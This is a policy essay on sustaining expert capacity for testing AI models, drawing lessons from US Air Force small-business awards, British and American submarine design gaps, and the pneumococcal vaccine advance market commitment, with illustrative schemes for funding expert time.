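The US government normally shares classified information only with citizens who have passed a background investigation. An agency or approved contractor has to sponsor the application, so a hospital virologist who wants to be ready if the government needs her can't obtain clearance on her own.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Biologists without clearance can do plenty of the unclassified work, because much of virology is published in journals. But intelligence about what attackers have tried can be classified, and a biologist who cannot see it may write a scientifically sound question about a step that attackers already find easy.

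Suppose 300 virologists could write a good test, 200 of them are US citizens, and a quarter of those have clearance or are willing to spend months getting it. Only 50 could then work on the classified version. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, and the Energy Department issues its own clearances for access to it. Most people who could reliably judge a model's answer about weapon design therefore work, or used to work, for the government or its laboratories. Raising hourly pay can't quickly bring in new experts, because people can't learn the subject without clearance. IFP expects the centre to develop CBRN tests with the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which already have such experts.

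The European Commission restricts its staff posts to EU citizens, but contracts let it use expertise from further afield. SecureBio, for example, is American.

### Two kinds of Air Force competition

The European tender specifies most of what contractors must deliver. The best evidence on whether a government should do that, or let suppliers propose their own ideas, comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021), a study of US Air Force awards to small companies.

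The awards came from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small firms to develop new technology. The Air Force traditionally ran "conventional" competitions, in which it described the product it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

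Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares bidders just above and just below the award line. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the Air Force tries to pick the best firms, and they might have done better even without an award. In each competition, evaluators scored the proposals, and the Air Force funded them from the top of the ranking until it reached the limit on awards. If it had money for three of ten proposals, the third and fourth were probably of similar quality, but only the third got an award.

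The researchers combined many competitions and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

later success = a + τ × won + f(rank relative to the line) + differences between competitions + chance

Here "won" is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser. The function f accounts for any tendency of better-ranked firms to do better even without an award. The effect of winning, τ, is the jump in later success at the line between losers and winners.

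The method works only if neither firms nor officials can place a particular firm just above the line. That is plausible because a firm did not know in advance how its rivals would score or where the line would fall. But the results apply to firms near the line, and an outstanding firm might gain more or less from an award.

### What the awards changed

Among firms near the cutoff for winning, an open award raised the chance of later getting venture capital by about 5 percentage points, an increase equal to roughly two-thirds of the average rate. It also raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by 7 or 8 points, which suggests that the armed forces were adopting the technology.

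Conventional awards did not measurably improve either outcome, but they made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. The difference is more striking because the first open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with about $150,000 for conventional ones.

A narrow specification can produce this pattern in several ways. A coating designed for one kind of military aircraft may have no civilian buyer, so investors have little reason to back it. Officials also can't ask for things they haven't thought of. A firm that wins an award learns how to write proposals and what officials want. That helps it win the next one even if nobody uses its product, and some firms make a business of winning such awards.

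Open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of military work, which could explain part of the difference. The regression discontinuity does not rule this out, because it compares winners with losers within each kind of competition, and firms were not randomly assigned to either kind. But Howell and colleagues found that differences between the firms did not explain the whole gap, and that conventional awards did better when their topics were less specific. Both findings suggest that the freedom to propose an idea also mattered.

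### An open call for ideas, then a fixed test

Open calls could help an AI regulator discover dangers it has not thought of. For example, a toxicologist at a poison centre might notice that chatbots keep recommending a harmful home remedy. She has no obvious way to offer that knowledge under a tender that specifies six subjects and a list of deliverables, unless a contractor happens to ask her.

A regulator also needs a fixed test to compare models. If one model gets 60% on one contractor's virology test and a rival gets 45% on another contractor's, the second test may just be harder. Even with the same questions, the scores are comparable only if the contractors give each model similar tools and the same number of attempts. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes this argument about the US military, which it says lacks standard AI safety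 tests and relies too much on vendor-led pilot projects.

A regulator could make open awards first and then pay for fixed tests. From the €1.8 million for CBRN risks, the AI Office could have offered six open awards of €50,000 for evidence of a danger that existing tests miss. That would have left €1.5 million to turn the best ideas into fixed tests and run them on every model. The small awards would also have given newcomers the past project they need to bid for a larger contract. The European workshops leave some room for new ideas, but only after the AI Office has chosen the contractors.

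Open calls might do less for AI evaluation than they did for the Air Force, where they succeeded partly because many of the firms could also sell their technology to civilian customers. A contractor can't sell other customers a test that has to stay private to the Commission, although it can sell them its general expertise. The most obvious of these customers are AI developers, and working for them would make the contractor less independent.

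The study also measured firms' performance. It did not track whether skilled people stayed in their field or whether winners trained beginners, and a firm can attract investors while its best engineers leave. Open awards may help find new experts but do little to keep them, particularly if an award lasts only a few months.

The European contracts offer three years of work, which is much steadier than a project on Mercor. But unlike contracts that a navy places partly to keep its designers in practice, they pay for workshops, tests and briefings. A contractor can provide all of these with experienced people it already knows, and has no obligation to train a junior virologist.

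The CBRN and sociotechnical contracts also end within a few months of each other, around the start of 2029. As with grants, the AI Office could keep specialists from leaving early by choosing the next contractors a year before the current contracts end.

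## Keeping designers employed between orders: nuclear submarines

Navies that buy nuclear submarines also have to keep specialists between contracts, sometimes for a decade or more. Submarine designers must fit a reactor, weapons and living quarters into a hull that makes very little noise and withstands the pressure of deep water. No other ship requires all these skills, so designers without a submarine to work on have few ways to stay in practice. A government can pay them through the years without orders, or let them go and rebuild the team later. Britain let many of its designers go in the 1990s, with little idea of what rebuilding would cost.

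### The gap before Astute

One shipyard, at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England, has built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines. New classes used to arrive every eight to ten years, so designers could move from one to the next. But 16 years passed between Vanguard, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles, and Astute, an attack submarine, according to *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005), a study for Britain's Ministry of Defence by RAND, an American research organisation.

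Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, according to RAND's later history of the programme, *Learning from Experience* (2011). Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard took orders for a naval tanker and amphibious ships, which kept some designers employed but gave them little practice with submarines. When Astute began, the yard had to divide its remaining designers among all three projects.

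Designers who leave rarely come back. RAND found that other industries wanted their skills, and that recruits saw submarine design as an uncertain career. Barrow is also remote and has few other employers for engineers. Developing someone who can lead a whole design takes 10 to 15 years.

### What Barrow no longer knew how to do

In March 1997 the ministry signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi to design Astute and build the first three boats. GEC Marconi had never designed a submarine. It had bought the Barrow yard in 1995, but its design team worked at Farnborough, near London, far from the people who had worked on Vanguard.

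The yard lacked people who could plan a complicated submarine build and check its quality. Few designers in Britain had used three-dimensional design software, and the software needed extensive changes before it could be used to design a submarine. Many suppliers had left the business. Barrow had not tested a new nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost 17 years.

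Construction started when few of the drawings were complete. The contract paid the yard for milestones such as the amount of pipe installed, so the yard put in pipes before the design was ready and later had to tear some out.

By August 2002 the Astute programme was more than three years late. The ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, which supplied about 100 experienced designers and managers from 2003. Britain could get their help only because an ally still employed them. About a dozen worked at Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer building methods. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director.

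In 2009 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the first boat was 57 months behind schedule and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price.

### How much the gap cost

The gap between orders was only one cause. The ministry had transferred responsibility for the design to the contractor under a policy it called "eyes on, hands off", and had cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. The ministry also expected only four of the 13 main systems to need a new design, but ten were new or heavily modified.

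Part of the overrun may also be due to a price that was never realistic. During negotiations, the allowance for unexpected problems fell from £451 million to £133 million. RAND warned in 2005 that it would be hard to separate the effect of the gap from the effects of other factors.

Even so, keeping a core of designers would probably have been worth the money. RAND estimated that Britain needed about 200 people to preserve its design skills, at a cost of perhaps £15 million a year. Ignoring inflation, ten years of this would have cost £150 million, which Britain would have recovered by preventing one-ninth of the overrun. But keeping the Vanguard designers would not have preserved any skill with the new software, because they had worked with two-dimensional drawings and wooden mock-ups.

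RAND's history criticizes the ministry for not foreseeing the gap's effects or budgeting for the cost of rebuilding. It does not conclude that Britain should necessarily have avoided the gap.

### RAND's model of rebuilding a workforce

The United States faced a similar gap a few years later. Design work on the Virginia class was ending, and the next submarine design was not due to start until about 2014. *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a RAND study for the US Navy by John Schank and colleagues, compared the cost of keeping a core of designers with the cost of dismissing the workforce and rebuilding it later.

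They assumed that the new design would take 35 million hours of work over 15 years. They estimated that a new class takes 15,000 to 20,000 working years, which means an average of 1,000 to 1,300 people over that period. In each three-month step of their model, some people leave, the shipyard hires up to a limit, and the model calculates how much work the staff can do given their experience. Unfinished work carries over and delays the design, and each 1% of delay adds 1% to the cost.

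The main study used figures from the shipyards, but an appendix shows how the model works with simpler ones. In this example, 3% of staff leave each year before retirement, and the yard can increase its workforce by at most 25% a year. New recruits do half as much as experienced designers and take eight years to catch up. The full model can also limit how many newcomers are trained at once, based on the number of mentors. If each mentor can train three newcomers, a team with two mentors and 15 newcomers can train only six at a time.

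The table shows the simplified example's results for different numbers of people kept through the gap, compared with keeping enough for the new design's busiest period.

| Workforce kept, as a share of the peak | Extra cost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 25% | 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | None |
| 75% | 4% | None |

The delay grows so sharply because of the hiring limit. A team that can grow by at most 25% a year needs just over three years to go from 50 people to 100, but more than ten years to go from ten to 100, even if nobody leaves. Raising the limit shortens the delay but hardly changes the cost. The cost falls if recruits learn faster, which has little effect on the delay.

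### What a core would cost

The main study added the cost of paying designers during the gap and looked for the cheapest number of them to keep at each of the two American yards that design nuclear submarines.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Extra cost during the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gap plus new design, with a core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
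| New design without a core | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Delay without a core | About 3 years | About 7 years |

Newport News gained more from keeping a core partly because its aircraft carrier work was due to run out, which would have left it with fewer people to rebuild from. But at Electric Boat, keeping a core of more than about 1,400 people would have cost more than letting the workforce shrink. In DefenceTalk's *Navy Should Start Next Nuclear Submarine Design*, Schank therefore advised keeping "some designers and engineers at work during the gap".

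The two yards supplied the figures for hiring, leaving and productivity, and they stood to receive the money. RAND compared the figures with those from other shipyards, but a modest error could still wipe out the 10% saving at Electric Boat. The 36% saving at Newport News is less vulnerable to such an error. However, the model may understate the savings, because it assumes a yard can rehire people with the right skills however small its workforce becomes. Barrow's experience suggests that this is optimistic.

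### Useful work for the core

Designers kept on between orders need other design work. RAND considered upgrades to the Virginia class, but these rarely involve the shape of the hull. The Navy could also pay for designs that it did not intend to build, as Germany does every six years. Such projects usually employ only 25 to 50 people, who never learn whether their ideas would have worked in construction. Neither option gives much practice in fitting a whole submarine together. Work on surface ships or an ally's submarine could help if it came at the right time.

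Both yards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their ability to design new ones. If AI testing is similar, a virologist who spends the years between orders regrading old answers may lose the ability to write new tests.

The core also needs people of different ages. About 65% of Electric Boat's engineering support staff were over 50, and many could have retired before the next design began. Union rules can make it hard to keep younger staff, but a core of only veterans would have few people left to train recruits.

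The Navy needed to keep its own experts as well. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) recommended spending $30 million to $35 million a year on designers at Carderock, a Navy research centre, beyond what the centre's other work would pay for.

But RAND's first recommendation was that the Navy seriously consider avoiding the gap by starting the new design in 2009 and spreading it over 20 years. That would have cost about $2.9 billion at either yard, less than any option with a standby core. The drawbacks were that the technology might be out of date by the time the submarine went to sea, and that officials would have five more years to change their minds about what they wanted.

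Britain now plans regular orders too, and wants to build a submarine every 18 months. An analyst told Breaking Defense (2025) that this would require significant investment in people at Barrow.

A regulator could do the same with AI tests. If it expected to need 500 new questions over five years, it could order 100 a year instead of all 500 at once. The questions would also be more up to date.

### A panel of virologists

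This example, with invented figures, shows how the model might work for a small group of domain experts. A regulator has a panel of 20 virologists who write tests for AI models, and it orders no tests for three years. Without pay, 30% of the panel drop out each year because they take on other duties or lose touch with how models fail. About seven are left after three years (20 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

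When orders resume, 10% of the experienced members still leave each year. Each member can train one newcomer at a time, and training takes two years. The newcomers are already virologists, so they only have to learn to test AI. After two years, between five and six of the original seven remain and seven newcomers have finished training, which makes a panel of about 13. A second round of training brings the panel back to 20, so rebuilding takes four years, a year longer than the gap.

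If the regulator instead pays a core of 12 through the gap and replaces those who leave, the panel is back to 20 members after one two-year round of training. Recovery also depends heavily on how many newcomers each member can train at once. If each of the seven could train two, the panel would have 19 members after two years even without a paid core.

This assumes that the regulator can find virologists to train. If the profession had shrunk so much that recruits had to start as students, training might take ten years, and rebuilding the panel would take at least that long, however many students each member could teach.

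### Uncertain demand and other jobs

Suppose a virologist's time costs $200,000 a year. Most virologists can keep up their science in a university or hospital job, so the regulator might need to pay for only one day a week of practice in testing AI. A core of 12 virologists would then cost $480,000 a year, or $1.44 million over three years. Submarine designers have no such job, so a navy has to pay for nearly all of their time. If the regulator had to pay the 12 virologists full-time, they would cost $7.2 million over the same three years.

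Standby payments are therefore cheap while the profession is healthy, because other employers pay most of the cost of keeping experts in practice. If AI took away those jobs, the regulator's bill could rise fivefold, because a day's pay a week would no longer keep people in virology. Similarly, the promise of a later grant did not stop laboratory staff from leaving during a funding gap.

A navy can also be fairly sure that it will need another submarine, and roughly when, because the old ones wear out. Nobody knows whether a regulator will need a particular AI test in three years. If the regulator is certain to need the virologists, spending the $1.44 million is justified as long as having a full panel two years sooner is worth at least that much. If the chance is only one in five, the earlier panel has to be worth at least $7.2 million.

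The regulator can improve those odds by paying for a broad skill instead of a particular test. A team that could do nothing but maintain one exam would be a poor investment, because models may soon outgrow it, as they did Humanity's Last Exam. Virologists who can examine any new model's laboratory advice are more likely to be useful, whichever company makes it. (Buyers of vaccines face a similar choice when they pay for factory capacity before they know how many doses they will need.)

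### Paying people who do little

Standby payments can become a comfortable income for people who do little. The buyer is paying for readiness, which it can't easily judge until it places an order. The supplier has an incentive to describe all its staff as essential, and if it has no competitors, there is no other firm to show that fewer people could do the work.

The ministry had this worry about Barrow. It believed the yard's owner had made excessive profits on Vanguard, and it opened Astute to competition partly to bring the price down. A company with no experience of designing submarines made a cheaper bid, then bought the only yard that had the experience. Competition seems to do little for a buyer when only one team knows how to do the work.

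Keeping two design teams costs more than keeping one. RAND estimated that dividing the next American design between the two yards would raise its cost by 3 to 9%, or by 30 to 37% if the split increased the total work by a quarter. A panel of virologists would be easier to divide because its members can work separately. A regulator could recruit them from several institutions and open a few places to newcomers each year, so that nobody had a permanent claim to the money.

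It could also make standby pay depend on performance. For example, panel members might review a batch of AI answers every few months, some with planted errors, and lose their place if they missed too many. This would catch people who had stopped paying attention, but it would be a weaker test of whether they could recognise a new danger, because someone has to think of an error before planting it. Requiring each member to train a junior would give them useful work in quiet years and make the panel less dependent on its veterans.

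Experts paid by a regulator would depend less on AI developers, particularly if they were barred from working for developers at the same time. But that condition would be expensive. A doctor who worked one eight-hour day a week for 50 weeks at $180 an hour, the highest platform median for medicine, would earn $72,000 a year, compared with the $40,000 retainer in the example. Some experts might still prefer the retainer, since the platforms do not promise any hours.

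## Advance market commitments: the pneumococcal vaccine

With an advance market commitment, a funder promises a price and lets suppliers decide whether to invest, whereas a regulator that pays a panel to stand by has to decide how many people to keep. Governments and a foundation tried this kind of commitment on a large scale with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia.

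### The hold-up problem

Suppose a vaccine costs $2 a dose to make, and the cost of the factory, spread over every dose it will ever produce, adds another $1.50. A donor that buys vaccines for poor countries values a dose at $6, so the vaccine is well worth supplying at its full cost of $3.50 a dose.

But the donor and the firm agree on a price only after the firm has built the factory. By then the firm can't recover the $1.50 a dose it spent on building, so it gains from selling at any price above $2. That leaves $4 a dose for the two sides to divide. If the firm gets a quarter of that, the price is $3 and the firm loses 50 cents a dose. A firm that expects this loss will not build the factory.

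Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, work out the general case. A firm that is the only supplier adds capacity until the last dose is worth

production cost + factory cost / β

where β is the firm's share of the gains from bargaining. If the donor owned the factory, it would go on until the last dose was worth only the production cost plus the factory cost. In the example, the firm stops when the last dose is worth $8, and the donor would have continued to $3.50. If the value of a dose falls steadily from $12.50 for the first (for the child at greatest risk) to $3.50 for the 200 millionth, the firm builds a factory for 100 million doses, half of what is worth building.

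A promise made before the firm invests can solve this. If the donor commits to paying $3.60 a dose, the firm makes ten cents on each dose and the donor gets something worth $6. But the donor must be unable to back out. Kremer and colleagues assume that the donor locks the money in an account that can pay only for the vaccine. If the donor could get unspent money back, it would keep whatever it saved on the price and would bargain as hard as before.

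Experts could face the same problem. If AI took over much of a doctor's ordinary work, her training might be useful mainly to the few companies that already have considerable power over experts' pay.

### Terms of the programme

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 to encourage research on diseases like malaria. The first commitment had an easier target, pneumococcal vaccines, which were already in late trials. In 2007 the Gates Foundation and the governments of Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia pledged $1.5 billion for them. Pneumococcal disease was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year.

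*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms of the programme, which launched in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries. Firms competed for ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a firm that pledged X million a year secured X/200 of the $1.5 billion fund. The fund paid each firm its share on top of the price of its first doses.

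In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each pledged 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, which secured each company $225 million from the fund. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) reports that the fund added $3.50 to the price of each early dose, bringing it to $7.00. At $3.50 a dose, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, or roughly two years of full supply. Spread over all 300 million doses in a contract, it comes to 75 cents each. The subsidy was meant to help with the cost of research and factories, and the $3.50 price of later doses was meant to cover production.

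The firms had to deliver whatever Gavi ordered, up to their pledges, but Gavi did not have to order anything. UNICEF, Gavi's purchasing agent, guaranteed to buy only 20% of GSK's pledged supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. Those guarantees covered 4.5% of the doses in the ten-year contract, so GSK bore most of the risk of weak demand.

The $1.5 billion also covered only part of the cost. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if firms supplied the full 200 million doses a year for ten years, Gavi would need another $6.3 billion to pay for them.

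### Why the money depends on capacity

The original design paid a subsidy on each dose until the fund ran out. Kremer and colleagues prove that this gives a sole supplier no reason to build a larger factory, as long as the fund earns interest. At $3.50 a dose, the $1.5 billion fund would subsidise about 430 million doses. A firm selling 200 million doses a year would collect all the money in a little over two years. A firm selling 50 million a year would need more than eight years, but the interest would make up for the wait and the firm would avoid the cost of the larger factory.

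Under the rule Gavi adopted, a firm that pledged 50 million doses could get at most a quarter of the fund, so each extra dose of capacity brought in more money.

Snyder and colleagues estimated the difference with a model that uses round numbers. The table shows how many million doses firms would supply each year.

| Assumption | Share of the fund tied to pledged supply | No such limit |
|---|---|---|
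| One manufacturer | 200 | 55 |
| Two manufacturers | 200 | 187 |
| Three manufacturers | 200 | 200 |
| One manufacturer and an even chance that nobody wants the vaccine | 0 | 37 |

Competition helps in this model because each firm wants to collect the money before its rivals do. But Kremer and colleagues assume that firms bargain over prices after building their factories, and find that the original design adds no capacity however many firms take part.

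The last line of the table shows a risk in copying the programme. A firm that must commit to a large supply to get the money may refuse altogether if it doubts that anyone will buy. In the model, guarantees as small as UNICEF's were enough to restore the full 200 million doses.

In theory, the best contract pays only if the firm supplies a specified amount. Paying for the factory is riskier, because the firm could sell the building afterward, or build a shabby one and abandon it.

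### What the programme achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, using more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the children in Gavi countries had received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, by far the most populous of these countries, started only in 2017, in just five states.

GSK and Pfizer were the only suppliers for most of the decade. The price had fallen to $2.90 a dose by 2019, when the Serum Institute of India qualified as a supplier, reportedly at $2. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children had been immunised by early 2020, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

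That estimate is for the vaccines. To judge what the commitment added, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. In Gavi countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the slower pace, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

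The programme had immunised about 143 million children by 2018, so the comparison implies that a little under half of those immunisations were due to the commitment. If the same proportion applies to lives saved, the commitment saved about 330,000.

### How much was due to the commitment

Even the lower figure may be too high. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Snyder and colleagues point out that changes in funding priorities and early worries about safety may have slowed down rotavirus vaccine, which would make the commitment look more effective by comparison. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that coverage of pneumococcal vaccine was three to four times as high as for two other vaccines at the same stage. It credits the commitment, but also an earlier recommendation from the World Health Organization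 (WHO) and a separate Gavi scheme to speed up new vaccines.

These comparisons also don't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the money. Gavi might have done as well by spending an extra $1.5 billion through its usual purchasing.

The choice of disease makes the programme a poor test of whether commitments encourage invention. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. GSK had also opened a $411 million plant in Singapore, able to make 300 million doses a year, before it signed its contract. It pledged a tenth of that capacity to Gavi. The 2007 announcement may have encouraged GSK to build a bigger plant, but GSK presumably also planned to sell to richer customers.

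Kremer and colleagues reply that the vaccine was so cost-effective, at $83 for each year of healthy life saved, that even a small chance of speeding up its adoption would justify the programme. This is a good argument for buying the vaccine but a weaker one for buying it through an advance market commitment, because it would also support any other method that had a small chance of speeding up adoption.

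All three disclose that they served with Berndt on the expert group that helped design the programme. The group recommended tying the money to pledged supply. Their role makes later assessments more important, though it doesn't invalidate the analysis.

The final evaluation, published by Gavi after the pilot ended in 2020, drew on interviews with 71 experts and compared the uptake of three other vaccines. It found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines, but it found that supply had grown, especially up to about 2016, because manufacturers were more confident of demand. Serious shortages still occurred in the first three or four years. Gavi's demand forecasts were consistently too optimistic, which later reduced manufacturers' confidence. Suppliers competed little on price because the third one arrived late.

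The evaluation concludes that the commitment probably raised coverage and saved lives, although demand might have been high without it. The programme seems to have got more of an existing vaccine to poor countries sooner, by an uncertain amount.

### Whether the firms were overpaid

Campaigners argued that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues answer that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which a firm would take part. That price can be well above production cost, because the firm has to pay for its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. Only the firm knows its lowest price, and if the offer is below it, children don't get the vaccine.

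They compare the $3.50 price with an offer of $2. Suppose Gavi could spend the savings on other programmes that cost $1,638 for each year of healthy life saved, which just meets the WHO's standard for "highly cost-effective". Then $3.50 is the better offer if there is more than a 1.5% chance that the firms would refuse $2.

The result depends heavily on that alternative. If other programmes cost $150 per healthy year, the risk would have to exceed 25%. The pneumococcal vaccine cost $83, so $150 seems plausible for another good vaccine, and the critics have a stronger case than the 1.5% suggests. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. Under the first two contracts, each extra 50 cents per dose costs Gavi $300 million if it buys all the doses.

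Gavi still paid far less than other buyers. Lower-income countries in the Americas paid at least $12 a dose, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137.

### An illustrative commitment for expert time

The same structure could support a supply of experts to test AI. The terms below are invented to show how it might work.

Funders pledge $100 million over ten years and aim for 200,000 hours of expert time to be available each year. If each expert works one eight-hour day a week for 50 weeks, that takes 500 people. Hospitals, universities and companies bid to supply them. A supplier that commits 20,000 hours a year, or 50 people, secures a tenth of the fund, or $10 million. That supplier offers 200,000 hours in total over the ten years, so the fund pays it $50 an hour if buyers purchase every hour.

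| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Expert time (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $1.5 billion | $100 million |
| Yearly target | 200 million doses | 200,000 hours |
| Price cap for buyers | $3.50 a dose | $150 an hour |
| Extra payment from the fund | $3.50 on early doses | $50 on every hour |
| Secured by a supplier of 10% of the target | $150 million | $10 million |

Regulators, hospitals and other buyers pay up to $150 an hour from their own budgets, so the supplier receives up to $200. The cap should rise with wages. If pay grows by 3% a year, $200 in the tenth year is worth about $153 at the first year's pay levels, and the experts will have better offers. The contract should also require suppliers to pass on a minimum share of what they receive to the experts, perhaps three-quarters, since a platform like Mercor keeps about a third.

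If buyers buy every hour at the price cap, they will spend $300 million, three times the pledge. Funders would need to know in advance that buyers had this money. A law requiring outside testing could create some of the demand.

The vaccine fund paid early because a factory's costs come early. An expert team costs money every year, so it makes more sense to pay the $50 evenly. A supplier that had collected all of its $10 million after two years would have less reason to maintain its team in year eight.

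Suppliers would also need some protection against weak demand. The same $100 million could back a promise to buy a quarter of the hours each year. In a year with no buyers, the fund would buy 50,000 hours at $200 each, for $10 million. If buyers took all 200,000 hours, the extra $50 on each would also cost $10 million. At any level of demand between these two, the fund would spend no more than that. A quarter is far more generous than UNICEF's guarantee, but a supplier whose other hours went unsold would still struggle to keep 50 people.

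**Proof of competence.** A supplier could fake a pool of experts more easily than a factory, for example by pledging the hours of people who registered on its platform years ago and have since moved on. The contract should therefore count only named experts who still spend most of their week practising in their own field, and each expert should count for only one supplier. Every year these experts would assess new cases without help, and experts from outside the supplier would mark the results. If five of the 50 failed and the supplier did not replace them, its commitment would fall to 18,000 hours and its payments by a tenth.

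The penalty for missed hours should make it unprofitable for suppliers to promise hours they haven't kept available. Suppose keeping an hour available costs a supplier $20 in training and scheduling, and buyers order one hour in four. A supplier that falsely promises an hour saves $20 and gets caught a quarter of the time. The penalty for each missed hour must then exceed $80 ($20 divided by 0.25), before counting lost sales. At $100 per hour, failing to deliver 2,000 ordered hours would cost $200,000. Suppliers should be able to send a qualified substitute so that an ordinary illness doesn't trigger the penalty.

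### Keeping experts and training new ones

Retaining today's experts is a near target, like a vaccine in late trials. They already have the skill, so a funder can test it before signing a contract. The main question is how many hours of their work to secure. The illustrative fund suits this purpose.

Training new experts is a distant target, because a student who starts when the fund opens may qualify just as it closes. Kremer and colleagues find that the total reward for distant products has to cover the cost of development as well as capacity. Even the original design, which does not increase a sole supplier's capacity, can lead a firm to begin research if the fund is large enough.

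A funder could, for example, promise a training hospital $200,000 for each new specialist in a field that AI oversight needs. The $100 million would pay for 500 specialists. But at 5% interest, $200,000 paid in ten years is worth about $123,000 today, and the hospital has to pay its trainees in the meantime.

It is also hard to specify ten years ahead what a useful specialist will know. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the country receiving a vaccine should pay a small part of the price, so that it can refuse a product that meets the written terms but is useless. They would not leave this decision to the donor because, once the money is committed, the donor and the firm can both gain by approving a useless product and sharing the fund. For specialist training, the equivalent would be to pay the hospital only after an independent employer had hired the specialist at its own expense.

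Funding experts' training with grants and then committing to buy hours from those who qualify would probably work better than doing either alone. The Serum Institute's vaccine had substantial grant-type funding as well as the prospect of Gavi's orders. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues find in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that in emergencies, when speed matters most, buyers should fund manufacturing capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

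After the first two contracts, Gavi still had 70% of its money for later pledges. An expert fund could similarly reserve 40,000 hours a year, worth $20 million, for people who qualified after it opened. Otherwise, suppliers might meet their pledges entirely by hiring experienced staff away from hospitals.

### Where the analogy weakens

Experts can quit, unlike a vaccine factory. If a tenth of a supplier's experts leave each year, only about 19 of the original 50 will remain in the tenth year, so the supplier has to recruit constantly. Experts who are hard to replace can also demand a raise once the supplier has promised hours and faces a $100 penalty for each hour it fails to deliver. This may be good for the experts, but suppliers would expect it and pledge fewer hours.

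Quality is also harder to certify for expert work than for vaccines. A regulator can approve a vaccine and then test samples from each batch, but an expert who passes an assessment may later skim her work, and only other experts can tell. Those experts may disagree about the hardest cases, as reviewers did over Humanity's Last Exam.

The need for expertise also changes faster than the need for a vaccine. Gavi misjudged demand for one well-understood vaccine, and funders would find it much harder to predict how many hours of virology or tax law AI oversight will need in 2036. They could reserve the right to move a fifth of the hours to other fields each year, but a supplier that has trained virologists would lose its investment if the funder switched to tax law. Kremer and colleagues warn of the same problem with vaccines, where a donor that interprets the specifications too strictly can bring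 back the hold-up that the commitment was supposed to prevent.

### Proposals in AI safety

No one seems to have developed a proposal for an advance market commitment for expert time. The closest ideas concern technology. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, suggests a commitment to buy a set number of devices that would let data centres run AI models but not train new ones. He thinks hardware suits this approach because buyers can specify what they need in detail, and doubts that anyone could do the same for a solution to alignment. Others have suggested subsidising early sales of tools for auditing models. A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that was considering a commitment for "AI Safety" credits, but does not explain what a credit would be.

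None of these suggestions includes a price, a quantity and a contract. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its funds, recommends spending a few million dollars on choosing targets and working out the legal details before committing billions. The vaccine programme needed a lot of this work. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, convened a group to study the idea in 2003. GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts seven years later, for vaccines that were already in late development when the group first met.

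## Required audits and industry fees

A fund for expert time works only if somebody wants to buy the hours, and a law can create that demand. If every large AI developer had to undergo an outside test each year, evaluators could hire people for longer than one project. Accounting firms recruit graduates every year partly because listed companies have to buy an annual audit. The quality of the tests would still depend on who picks the testers, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work.

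### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how such tests could work for "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Private organisations, for profit or not, would see confidential information and judge the whole company instead of a single product. An auditor who examines only the public chatbot may miss a riskier model the company uses internally, or a safety filter it relaxes a week after the test.

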